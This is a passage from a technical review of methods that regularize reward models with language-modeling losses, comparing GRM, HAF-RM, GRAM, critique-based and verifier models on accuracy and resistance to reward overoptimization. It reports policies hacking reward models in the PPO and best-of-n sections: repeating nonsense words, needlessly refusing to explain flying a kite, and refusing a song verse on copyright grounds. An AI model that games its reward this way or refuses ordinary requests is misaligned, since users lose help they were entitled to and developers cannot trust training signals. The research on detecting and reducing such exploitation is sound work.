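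Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, point out that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the score, where a small change to a response, such as unusual formatting, raises the score a lot without improving the answer. A reward model could rank ordinary pairs well and still have such peaks. GRM's added loss doesn't penalize them directly, so it can help only if better hidden states make them rarer or smaller.

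Experiments confirm that a more accurate reward model is not always harder to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their judgments of stories as text. Training made these models much better at predicting a gold model's labels. The researchers also trained policies against the reward models that reason before answering, using both trained and untrained versions. The policies' gold scores crossed late in the run, so the less accurate reward model produced the better policy for at least part of it.

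Yang and colleagues' results with label smoothing support the same conclusion. Label smoothing had raised the 7B reward model's RewardBench score when training data was scarce, but in the optimization experiments, the model trained with it was easier to exploit than the other baselines. Gold scores fell rapidly under both best-of-n sampling and PPO. If their code matched the misprinted formula in their paper, though, the difference would reflect only variation between runs.

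### Best-of-n sampling

To test GRM under optimization, Yang and colleagues had a gold reward model label 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, then trained 2B and 7B proxy reward models on those labels. The policy, gemma-2B-it, wrote up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. Each proxy selected its highest-scoring response, and the gold model scored the selections. With 405 responses, the KL divergence is

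$$\log 405 - \frac{404}{405} \approx 6.004 - 0.998 = 5.006$$

so the experiment covers divergences from 0, where the policy writes a single response and the proxy has no choice, to about 5.

With the 7B proxies, GRM raised the average gold score by about 1.5, while the ordinary reward model raised it by only about 0.5. If gold scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the gold model gives a response selected with GRM about an 82% chance of beating a typical unselected one, compared with about 62% for a response selected with the ordinary reward model.

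Some of the baselines, including the ordinary 7B reward model, stopped improving or got worse at divergences above 4, which corresponds to about 147 responses per prompt, so generating the other 258 did not help. GRM's gold score rose throughout the range with both the 2B and 7B proxies, although its advantage was smaller with the 2B ones. The margin loss and the ensembles also made reward models more robust, especially an ensemble that used the lowest of its three scores, but neither did as well as GRM.

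These results show only that if GRM has a peak, it lies beyond 405 responses. Few developers would generate more than that, so the limit hardly matters for best-of-n sampling. It matters more for reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from its starting point.

GRM's two-layer reward head may account for part of the difference, as in some of the accuracy tests. Yang and colleagues report no optimization experiment that separates the effects of the head and the loss.

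### PPO without a KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the policy already writes, but PPO changes the policy, so it can exploit the reward model's errors on text that the starting model would almost never produce. Yang and colleagues used the same proxies to train gemma-2B-it with PPO for one pass over the 20,000 training examples, then tested it on the same 1,000 held-out prompts. They set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0, so the reward did not discourage the policy from drifting far from its starting point, although PPO still restricted the size of each update.

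With the baseline reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training while the proxy score kept rising, whereas both scores rose together with GRM. This held for proxies built on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B.

Sample responses to one prompt illustrate the falling scores. A beginner asks how to get a simple diamond-shaped kite into the air. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model describes the conversation in the third person and suggests that the human do some research. The one trained with the margin loss says it can't give specific instructions without knowing more about the person's situation. The policy trained with GRM gives step-by-step instructions, although it also oddly tells the user to attach the kite securely to a pole. The first two responses resemble the excessive caution and redundancy that Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling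 for Stable RLHF*, list as typical results of prolonged optimization against a learned reward model.

The ensemble that used the lowest of three scores failed in a different way. It had been one of the stronger baselines in best-of-n sampling, but after PPO its policy answered the kite question with a few words of English followed by two nonsense words repeated many times. The starting model would rarely write such text, so best-of-n sampling had little chance of selecting it. All three reward models evidently scored it highly, and PPO trained the policy to produce it. The policy trained on the average of the three scores answered the same question well. Yang and colleagues chose these examples, so they do not show how common each failure is.

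Removing the KL penalty makes the test demanding, but it probably exaggerates how much GRM would help in practice, because a developer with an ordinary reward model would normally use a penalty or stop training before the policy got worse. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects have dropped the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, but warn that doing so with a learned reward model risks reward hacking (exploiting the score). It would be more practical to compare the highest gold scores reached with GRM and with the ordinary reward model at any point in training. Even then, a robust reward model has the advantage that the developer doesn't need to know exactly when to stop.

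### Random label noise

Yang and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that 20% to 30% of labels in human preference data are noisy. To imitate this, they randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 25% of the training pairs and repeated both experiments, apparently with the 2B proxies. Overoptimization was worse than before for most baselines. GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterward.

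This is a useful test of overfitting, but random swaps are an unusually harmless kind of labeling error. Suppose labelers prefer a response with probability p. After a quarter of the labels have been swapped, the probability that it appears as the chosen response is

$$p' = 0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

which is above one half exactly when p is. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore learn the same ranking from the noisy labels as from the clean ones. Only the gaps between scores would shrink. A response that labelers always preferred would lead by log 3, or about 1.1 points, instead of by as much as training allowed.

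The swaps do harm because the data is limited. A large network can memorize the wrong labels, and almost any regularizer might reduce this memorization. Real labelers also make systematic mistakes, such as consistently preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. More data won't correct that kind of error, and a regularizer has no information that would let it do so. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not reflect real conditions and that they couldn't afford experiments with human labels.

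The noise also affected GRM's added loss. After the swaps, a quarter of the responses used as good examples in the SFT loss were ones the gold model had rejected. GRM still worked, which suggests that the loss can help even when some of the responses are bad.

### GPT-4o's verdict

As a check that doesn't depend on the gold model, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the policies trained against GRM with those trained against the ordinary reward model. They used 100 random test prompts and randomized the order of the two responses. The intervals below reflect only sampling error and exclude ties.

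| Proxy reward models | GRM wins | Ties | GRM losses | GRM's share of decided comparisons (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 68 | 5 | 27 | 72% (63–81%) |
| 7B | 73 | 6 | 21 | 78% (69–86%) |

The choice of prompts can't explain these results. But the intervals don't include variation between training runs, and Yang and colleagues report only one comparison for each size of reward model. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies with different random seeds, so the uncertainty about the method is larger than the table shows.

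The ordinary reward model's policy may also have been easy to beat. Its gold score had been falling since early in training, so if GPT-4o judged the final policies, it compared GRM's policy with one that had already deteriorated. A comparison with the starting model would have shown whether GRM improved the policy or just avoided making it worse. GPT-4o may also favor longer or more detailed answers, as many language models do when judging, and Yang and colleagues don't report response lengths alongside the win rates.

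### How good is the gold model?

The gold model is a version of Mistral 7B Instruct fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, even the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. Here the 7B proxies are as large as the gold model and appear to start from the same family of pretrained weights. The gold model's main advantage is far more training data.

This means a proxy and the gold model could share errors. If both overrate confident answers, for example, a policy can raise the gold score by exploiting that error. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but a rising one is weaker evidence against it. Shared errors could also make GRM look better than the ordinary 7B reward model, because GRM is designed to keep its hidden states close to those of the pretrained network, and the gold model may have kept many of the same features.

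But shared errors probably don't explain most of GRM's advantage. GRM also did better with the 2B proxies, which come from a different pretrained model, Gemma. GPT-4o's judgments also agree with the gold scores.

The amount of training data may limit the results more. All of these experiments used 20,000 preference pairs, half as many as the smaller of the two main accuracy experiments. GRM improved accuracy most when data was scarce, and the same may be true of robustness. A 7B proxy trained on the gold model's labels could in principle learn to copy the gold model almost exactly, so most of its errors must come from having too few examples or from overfitting to them. Yang and colleagues don't report how proxies trained on 400,000 pairs behave under optimization.

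The policy had only 2 billion parameters in every experiment, including those with 7B reward models. A more capable policy can write wrong answers that are harder to recognize, and GRM might also give these high scores. But such a policy might also start with better responses and gain less from exploiting the reward model's errors, so it's unclear whether exploitation would increase or decrease.

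### A second group's tests

Zhang and colleagues used the same gold model and the same 2B policy. In their familiar setting, they trained the reward models on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and took the policy's prompts from the same collection. In their unfamiliar setting, they trained the reward models on Skywork80K, which has about 80,000 pairs, but still took the prompts from Unified-Feedback. The table gives their description of how the gold score changed under optimization.

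| Setting | Optimization | Ordinary reward model | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | PPO | Rises slowly, then falls | Rises quickly, then falls |
| Familiar, 2B proxies | Best-of-n | Falls | Rises slowly, then levels off |
| Unfamiliar, 2B proxies | PPO | – | Rises |
| Unfamiliar, 2B proxies | Best-of-n | Better than GRM | Falls |
| Unfamiliar, 7B proxies | Both | No clear exploitation | No clear exploitation |

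The results in the familiar setting support the claim that GRM is more robust than an ordinary reward model, but not that it prevents overoptimization. GRM's gold score fell during PPO, although Yang and colleagues had seen it keep rising in a very similar experiment. Longer training or a different random seed could explain the difference.

GRM's worst result came from best-of-n sampling with the 2B proxies in the unfamiliar setting. Zhang and colleagues don't compare GRM directly with the ordinary reward model there, but they compare both with a third method, which combines the scores of an ordinary reward model and a separate model that predicts ratings of several attributes. The combination did better than GRM but worse than the ordinary reward model alone, so the language-modeling loss seems to have made the reward model easier to exploit in this test.

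Some of that fall might reflect a difference in preferences rather than exploitation. The gold model learned its preferences from Unified-Feedback, while the proxies in this setting learned theirs from Skywork80K. If the Skywork pairs kept their original labels, as seems likely, a proxy could select exactly the responses those labels favor and still receive a low gold score. Relabeling the Skywork pairs with the gold model would remove this difference and show how well the proxies handle unfamiliar prompts. It is also unclear, as noted earlier, which weight Zhang and colleagues used for GRM's added loss, and too large a weight could have weakened the reward model before optimization began.

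The gold score rose steadily in both settings with Zhang and colleagues' method. But that method also learns from human ratings of attributes, which GRM didn't have. The result therefore shows that learning from these extra ratings worked better here than text prediction, but not that text prediction is useless.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GRM levels off because it limits adversarial exploitation but has no theoretical guarantee of minimizing errors on preference pairs. This is hard to reconcile with their results in the familiar setting, where the ordinary reward model's gold score fell even though that model trains only to reduce errors on pairs. They also tested ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length. In the unfamiliar setting with the 2B proxies, ODIN's gold score rose slightly under best-of-n sampling but fell under PPO, so the policy must have been exploiting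 something besides length.

### Does the benefit depend on the base model?

Wang and colleagues compared their generative method, GRAM, with baselines that included a reward model trained with GRM's SFT loss. They trained versions of this baseline from two Llama models on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and found that the loss helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one.

| Accuracy (%) | 8B, ordinary | 8B, with SFT loss | 3B, ordinary | 3B, with SFT loss |
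|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | 69.3 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench | 74.1 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 72.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model. Size alone probably isn't the reason, since Yang and colleagues saw gains with a 2B model. The 3B model might have needed a different weight on the loss, or the results might be due to chance differences between training runs. Either way, a developer can't assume that adding the loss will give a better reward model to optimize against.

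Wang and colleagues ran a best-of-n experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy and up to 244 responses per prompt. A separate "oracle" reward model, trained on other preference data, served as the gold model. The baselines' oracle scores fell once the KL divergence exceeded 3, or about 54 responses, but GRAM's did not. Wang and colleagues describe the baselines only as a group, so the written results don't show whether the one with the SFT loss also declined. If it did, it failed much earlier than GRM did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

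The follow-up, *GRAM-R²* (2025), tests several reward models with PPO and reports results similar to those under best-of-n sampling. The researchers credit their new model's explicit reasoning with reducing the risk of overoptimization. They name an earlier GRAM model among the comparisons, but not an ordinary reward model with an added language-modeling loss, so the experiment provides little evidence about GRM.

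### Updating the reward model during training

Even a very robust reward model may eventually fail if it stays fixed while the policy changes. Huang and colleagues therefore update the reward model during reinforcement learning. Their method, R2M, gives it the policy's current hidden states and retrains a small part of it after each policy update. R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, by 5.2% to 8.0% compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without it.

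GRM is meant to improve the reward model's features before optimization starts, while R2M adjusts how the model scores responses as the policy changes. The two could in principle be combined. But Huang and colleagues' baselines don't include a reward model trained with a language-modeling loss, so their results don't show whether GRM's features would still help once the reward model can adapt.

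## Which text and which generative loss work best?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of generative loss and text made little difference when preference data was plentiful. With less data, the SFT loss on chosen responses worked best, but training on text from web pages and books still produced at least half of its gain. Papers on later methods report bigger improvements, some of them from models that write a critique before scoring a response. Part of these models' improvement may come from the extra reasoning at test time rather than from the training loss.

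### GRM's three regularizers

Yang and colleagues tested the SFT loss against their two DPO losses, one with a frozen reference model and one without. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the 2-billion-parameter models:

| Added loss | Held-out (400K) | HHH (400K) | MT-Bench (400K) | Held-out (40K) | HHH (40K) | MT-Bench (40K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
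| DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| DPO, no reference model | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the three losses are within a point of each other on every test set. This doesn't fit well with the idea that GRM works by preserving the ability to generate text. The DPO loss doesn't directly reward good text prediction, yet it raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 5.8 points, almost as much as the SFT loss.

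With 40,000 pairs, the SFT loss scores highest on all three sets and the DPO loss with a reference model comes last. On HHH-Alignment, the SFT loss leads the reference-free loss by 2.1 points, or about 5 pairs in this small test set. Its lead over the DPO loss is 7.1 points, or about 16 pairs, which is harder to attribute to sampling noise.

One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends on the same labels as the reward loss, so a network that memorizes which of 40,000 responses won can lower both. Memorizing the winners doesn't lower the SFT loss, which requires the network to predict every word of the response. Another is that the DPO loss raises the chosen response's log-probability less strongly. It starts with strength β/2, compared with nearly β for the SFT loss, and weakens as the network learns to separate the two responses. Yang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

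The RewardBench comparison covered only the SFT loss and the reference-free DPO loss, with two base models, two amounts of data and two kinds of reward head. The SFT loss scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, but the gap was at most 1.3 points in seven of them. The exception was the 2B model with a linear head and 40,000 pairs, where the SFT loss scored 69.5 and the reference-free loss scored 61.7, below the ordinary reward model's 64.5. More than four-fifths of that 7.8-point gap between the two losses comes from the Reasoning group, where the SFT loss scored 77.0 and the reference-free loss 51.2. Reasoning scores also vary widely between other closely related models, so this result is weak evidence that the reference-free loss does harm. With the 7B model, the default head and 40,000 pairs, the reference-free loss was slightly ahead, at 78.6 to 78.4.

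None of this is a reason to change GRM's default, since the SFT loss never did much worse than the others.

### Preference text or general text?

The SFT loss could work by retaining what the network learned in pretraining or by adapting the network to preference data. To see whether the text used for this loss matters, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with an equal number of samples from RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, scientific papers and books.

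| Text for the added loss | Held-out (400K) | HHH (400K) | MT-Bench (400K) | Held-out (40K) | HHH (40K) | MT-Bench (40K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| RedPajama | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| Chosen responses | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

A network can learn little about chatbot responses from RedPajama, so training on it should help mostly by retaining old abilities, or through regularization in general. With 400,000 preference pairs, it worked about as well as training on the chosen responses. Adapting the network to chatbot responses therefore seems to add nothing at that size, perhaps because the reward loss already exposes the network to so many of them.

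With 40,000 pairs, general text was still nearly as good as the chosen responses on MT-Bench. On HHH-Alignment, it gave a gain of 4.2 points, half the 8.4-point gain from the chosen responses. The main evidence for adaptation is therefore a difference of about 9 pairs in one small test set. That difference could be real, but retention or plain regularization explains at least as much of the gain as adaptation does.

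Even the remaining half may not come from adaptation. The base model, gemma-2B-it, had already been fine-tuned for chat, while RedPajama resembles pretraining text. Training the network to predict RedPajama might preserve its general knowledge but weaken what it had learned about chat. If so, chosen responses would also be better for retaining what the network had already learned. A useful control would be to train on responses generated by gemma-2B-it, which would keep the network close to its starting point without showing it better answers.

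Matching the amount of text also makes the comparison less relevant to practice, because preference pairs are expensive and general text is nearly free. A developer with 40,000 pairs could add millions of documents. It's also unclear whether a loss weight α chosen for responses suits general text. If Yang and colleagues summed the loss over tokens, a long document would count for more than a short response at the same α, and they don't mention tuning α separately for RedPajama.

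The results count against Cheng and colleagues' worry about predicting narrow text. The narrower text did at least as well as RedPajama on most unfamiliar test sets, although probably with a much smaller weight on the loss.

### HAF-RM

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, arrived at nearly the same design as GRM's DPO regularizer. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who worked on the adversarial objective.) Their network has a reward head and a language head, and training minimizes

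$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{DPO}}$$

with α = 0.2. That is about 20 times the weight that Yang and colleagues gave the same loss. It doesn't contradict their finding that a weight of 0.1 is too large for GRM, because the DPO loss is much smaller than GRM's SFT loss on a typical response.

Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that the reward loss supervises only whole responses, while the policy loss supervises individual tokens. This is true only in a limited sense, because the DPO loss sends a gradient to every position but still gives one number per pair and doesn't mark which words made a response better.

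They trained a reward model on each of five datasets and tested each one on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Helpful and Harmless are the two parts of the data Bai and colleagues released. Beaver Safe concerns safety, and the other two contain people's choices between chatbot responses. The last five columns give HAF-RM's gain over an ordinary reward model in percentage points.

| Base model | Ordinary, average (%) | HAF-RM, average (%) | Helpful | Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Beaver Safe | AlpacaFarm |
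|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 69.5 | 74.1 | +12.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +8.0 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.1 | 71.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +10.2 | +7.1 | +5.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.2 | 76.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +2.1 | +7.9 | +6.8 |

The average gains of 3 to 5 points depend on a few large ones. Helpful and Beaver Safe account for 87% of Phi-2's total gain. The large gain on Helpful doesn't appear with either Mistral model, and no model gained as much as a point on Harmless. Across all 15 comparisons, the mean gain is 4.2 points, but the median is 2.4.

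Beaver Safe is the only dataset with a large gain for all three models. A model trained with the DPO loss alone beat HAF-RM there by 4 to 6 points. DPO training easily learns what separates good from bad responses in that dataset, and HAF-RM seems to get part of the benefit. With Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO alone averaged 75.9% over the five datasets, only 0.6 points below HAF-RM.

Some of the gain may also come from faster training. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that a model trained with the policy loss reached a given loss value in a fraction of the time taken by a model trained with the reward loss alone. By default they trained for 3,200 steps of 16 pairs, or 51,200 pairs, which is barely more than one pass over Beaver Safe. An ordinary reward model might have caught up with more training. For the Mistral models, HAF-RM also used three times the learning rate of the ordinary reward model,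 so the loss was not the only difference. The Phi-2 comparison is cleaner because both models used the same learning rate.

The models with the policy loss trained faster, but they also overfit sooner and needed early stopping. A regularizer should do nearly the opposite. The same kind of loss may act differently at the much smaller weight GRM uses.

### Does HAF-RM transfer?

To test transfer, Liu, Shen and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on others of the same type, either safety or chat. The average gains over ordinary reward models were 1.6 points for Phi-2, 0.9 for the Mistral base model and 2.3 for Mistral 7B Instruct. They also tested each model on the related parts of RewardBench, where the reported gains are much larger, at 8.35, 6.79 and 7.80 points respectively.

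The first of these is an error. Phi-2's gains after training on the five datasets were 1.36, 0.34, 6.08, 0.95 and −0.38 points, which add up to 8.35 and average 1.67.

The other two averages are correct, but they depend on three unusually large gains. When Mistral 7B Instruct was trained on AlpacaFarm, HAF-RM scored 91.6% on RewardBench and the ordinary reward model scored 58.8%, a difference of 33 points. The gains from the other four datasets average 1.6 points. With the Mistral base model, HAF-RM beat the ordinary reward model by more than 20 points when trained on AlpacaFarm or Chatbot Arena, but scored an average of 2.5 points lower when trained on the other three datasets. The median gain over all 15 comparisons is 1.7 points.

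In those three cases the ordinary reward model had learned little. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training dataset was 56.3%, 50.4% and 64.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. So HAF-RM's most impressive transfer results come from cases where ordinary training nearly failed. AlpacaFarm is also the smallest dataset, with about 8,700 training pairs, which fits the GRM finding that a generative loss helps most when data is scarce. Helping in such cases is useful, but it is different from improving the features of a reward model that already works.

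The reward head was essential for transfer. Models trained with only the DPO loss were 8.5 to 13.7 points less accurate than HAF-RM on the other datasets of the same type, and about 28 to 36 points less accurate on RewardBench.

HAF-RM had a modest advantage in best-of-n sampling. Phi-2 generated four responses per prompt, and a version of GPT-4 ranked them. The HAF-RM reward model picked the response GPT-4 ranked first 33.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary reward model and 25% for a random choice. With Mistral and eight responses, the figures were 18.2%, 16.0% and 12.5%.

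Liu, Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that joint training brings the hidden states closer to ideal ones. They start by safely assuming that a network trained on the policy loss ends up with a lower policy loss than one trained without it. To conclude that the hidden states also improve, they assume that errors in the language head's output closely track errors in the hidden states. Even then, their final inequality favors joint training only if the improvement in policy loss outweighs two other positive terms. The argument doesn't guarantee this, so they are right to present it as an intuitive explanation.

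### Learning to write both responses

GRAM changes the design more than HAF-RM does, because it has no reward head. The model reads a prompt and two responses, then predicts a token, "A" or "B", to indicate the better one. The score is the probability of that token, averaged over both orders of the responses so that position matters less. To score a single response during reinforcement learning, the developer has to supply a second one for comparison.

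Wang and colleagues train GRAM in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write both responses, one after the other, with no label saying which is better:

$$L_{\text{first}} = -\log \pi(y_a \mid x) - \log \pi(y_b \mid x, y_a)$$

In the second stage, the model learns to predict the label. Wang and colleagues apply label smoothing here and show that the resulting loss amounts to a Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large gaps between the logits of "A" and "B".

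GRAM writes no reasoning before it answers, so its results are informative about the training loss. Starting from two Llama models and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, Wang and colleagues got these accuracies:

| Reward model | RewardBench (8B) | HHH (8B) | RewardBench (3B) | HHH (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a reward head | 74.1 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Predicts "A" or "B" | 80.0 | 80.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
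| Same, with standard label smoothing | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| GRAM | 85.1 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

On RewardBench, more than half of GRAM's 11-point lead over the ordinary 8B reward model comes from replacing the reward head with a choice between two tokens. This change uses the pretrained language head, which should avoid the random early changes to the hidden states. It also puts both responses in the model's input together, while a reward head scores each one separately. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. On held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, however, the switch lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 69.3% to 66.8%.

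The generative first stage accounts for most of the remaining gain. When Wang and colleagues removed it, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. The first stage used the same response pairs as the second, without the labels, so the model still trained on all the preference data. But it had one less pass of training, which could explain some of the drop.

When GRAM's first stage trained on only one of the two responses, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with both. Learning to generate one response therefore gave about half of the full stage's gain, and learning to generate a second after it gave the rest. GRAM benefited from responses that were not selected for quality, whereas GRM's SFT loss uses only chosen responses.

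More surprisingly, GRAM performed comparably without its second stage, even though the model had never trained on a preference label and needed a special suffix to make it answer "A" or "B". The Llama models that Wang and colleagues started from had already learned to follow instructions, so they could probably judge responses fairly well before any of this training. If so, much of GRAM's accuracy comes from preserving and using that ability, and preference labels add relatively little.

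Wang and colleagues also varied the source of the text, which again tests adaptation against retention. They trained models on 100,000 unlabeled response pairs, then on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries.

| Text in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| No first stage | 56.5 |
| General responses, summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General responses, some summaries included | 71.6 |
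| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Training on unrelated text gained 10.9 points, 60% of the 18.2 points gained with summaries. This is close to the share that RedPajama provided on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs. The benefit of matching text is clearer here, since accuracy rises steadily as the text gets closer to the task. But even the unrelated text consisted of responses to prompts, so this experiment doesn't compare responses with books and web pages.

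A joint loss may also work differently from a separate training stage. With the same two Llama models, GRM's joint SFT loss helped only the larger one, while GRAM's separate first stage helped both. With separate stages, the two losses can't conflict within a training step, and there is no weight between them to tune. This could explain why GRAM's benefit was more consistent, but the two methods' architectures differ too much to be sure.

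The difference also appeared in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO against several reward models and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval. The policy started at 4.6%. It reached 5.3% with the reward model that used GRM's SFT loss, 8.8% with the generative model that had only label smoothing, and 12.6% with GRAM. The comparison didn't include an ordinary reward model, so it can't show whether adding the SFT loss helped. One sample response suggests that the policy could still exploit the reward model with the SFT loss. When asked for a verse of a song, the policy trained with that model refused on copyright grounds and then kept repeating "copyrighted".

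### Critiques before the score

The losses so far train the network to write responses, which is only indirectly related to judging them; writing critiques is closer to the task. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to write a critique of a response and then score it. Their method, CLoud, still uses the language head after training, whereas GRM can delete it.

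Training has three steps. First, the model learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger one, Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the originals. Finally, a new reward head learns to score each response from the prompt, the response and the model's own critique, while the language head keeps practicing critiques:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{critique}}$$

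The critique loss covers critiques of both the chosen and rejected responses. The reward head takes the hidden state at the end of the critique as input, so the critique can directly affect the score.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat ordinary reward models trained on the same preference pairs by 4.65 points with Llama 3 8B and 5.84 points with the 70B model. The gains were smaller in best-of-n sampling with 16 responses per prompt, where CLoud raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, by 1.84 points with the 8B reward model and 0.89 points with the 70B one.

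These comparisons change several things at once. CLoud trains on a generative loss, writes out its reasoning before scoring, and receives more information from the 405B model. That model chose the preferred response in every pair, so its critiques could help explain the labels, while the ordinary reward model received only the labels.

One of Ankner and colleagues' ablations helps separate the effect of the training loss from that of the reasoning. They trained a version of CLoud's reward head on the 405B model's critiques, then had it score responses using CLoud's own critiques, which differed from those it was trained on. When choosing among 16 responses, this version's win rate was 3.31 points below standard CLoud's for the 8B model and 1.56 points below for the 70B model. These gaps imply that it was also about 1.5 points (8B) and 0.7 points (70B) below an ordinary reward model that was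 never trained to write critiques.

In this setting, learning to write critiques improved the reward model only when the reward head had learned to use the kind of critique it would receive at test time. The mismatch between training and test critiques might have hidden some benefit from the language-modeling loss, because a reward head that uses critiques poorly could cancel out the gains from better features. A cleaner test would train a model on critiques and then have it score responses without writing any.

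More reasoning at test time helped little. When Ankner and colleagues had CLoud write several critiques of each response and averaged the scores, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by at most 0.70 points with the 8B model and 0.49 with the 70B model. Most of the benefit came from the first critique. Even one critique per response adds computation, since best-of-16 sampling then requires 16 critiques per prompt, while GRM adds no computation after training.

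A reward model can also benefit from critiques that it didn't write. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tests reward models trained on preference data with critiques from other language models. With LLaMA 7B as the base, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on all four RewardBench groups and on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. Critiques from the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B Chat lowered accuracy on three of these five. Poor critiques can therefore be worse than none, but the information in a good critique can help a reward model that doesn't need to generate text itself. This makes it harder to attribute CLoud's gains to preserved generative ability.

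### Verifiers that also solve problems

Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 mathematical verifier predicted text but learned its score from a separate loss. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested GRM, presented GenRM, which learns its score through text prediction too. The model reads a problem and an attempted solution, and its score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct. The same next-token loss trains the model on these verdicts and on a set of correct solutions mixed into the training data.

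GenRM doesn't use a new, randomly initialized head to turn hidden states into a number, which removes any conflict there may have been between two kinds of output. The correct solutions should help for the reason Cobbe and colleagues gave for their own language-modeling loss.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues report that the share of problems solved with best-of-n sampling rose from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, the grade-school math set from Cobbe and colleagues' paper, and from 5% to 45.3% on algorithmic tasks. When the verifier had to judge problems harder than those in its training data, the share solved on the MATH benchmark rose from 28% to 44.6%.

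But GenRM can also reason in writing before giving a verdict and take a majority vote over several attempts, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues report that it improves with more computation at test time. The headline figures reflect the whole system, so they can't be credited to the correct solutions in training alone. They also come from tasks with a right answer, where step-by-step checking is especially useful. CLoud's gains on open-ended prompts were far smaller.

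### From preserving text to reasoning in text

By 2025, research on generative reward models had largely moved toward models that write judgments. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, treats critiques as an alternative to scalar scores because they can rank responses, explain a judgment and suggest improvements. One of its examples is DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles for scoring. This model is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' GRM and doesn't test hidden-state regularization. GRAM's successor also added explicit reasoning, so the original GRAM (2025) remains the better evidence about what generative training does without explicit reasoning.

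*EnGRICH* (2026) trains generative reward models with critiques from people and examines the reasons they give as well as their choices. To do this, GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on two responses into a checklist of three to seven points and matches these with the claims in the model's critique. For a critique with a claims, a checklist with h points and a total match of M, the score is

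$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

If a critique makes 6 claims and 3 of them fully match points on a 4-point checklist, it scores 6/10, or 0.6. Irrelevant claims lower the score, and so does missing points that the person raised.

Unlike accuracy alone, this measure can catch a reward model that picks the right response for reasons no person gave. But it doesn't establish that the choice depends on the critique, since a model could write a sensible critique and still choose the longer response. A more direct test would be to edit the critique and check whether the choice changes.

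## Can hidden states be regularized without a language-modeling loss?

Several groups have improved reward models by shaping their hidden states with losses that don't involve predicting text. It's hard to say whether these losses work better or worse than text prediction, because only one of the methods below, SMORM, has been compared directly with GRM, and SMORM was trained on extra labels.

### Comparing hidden states along a response

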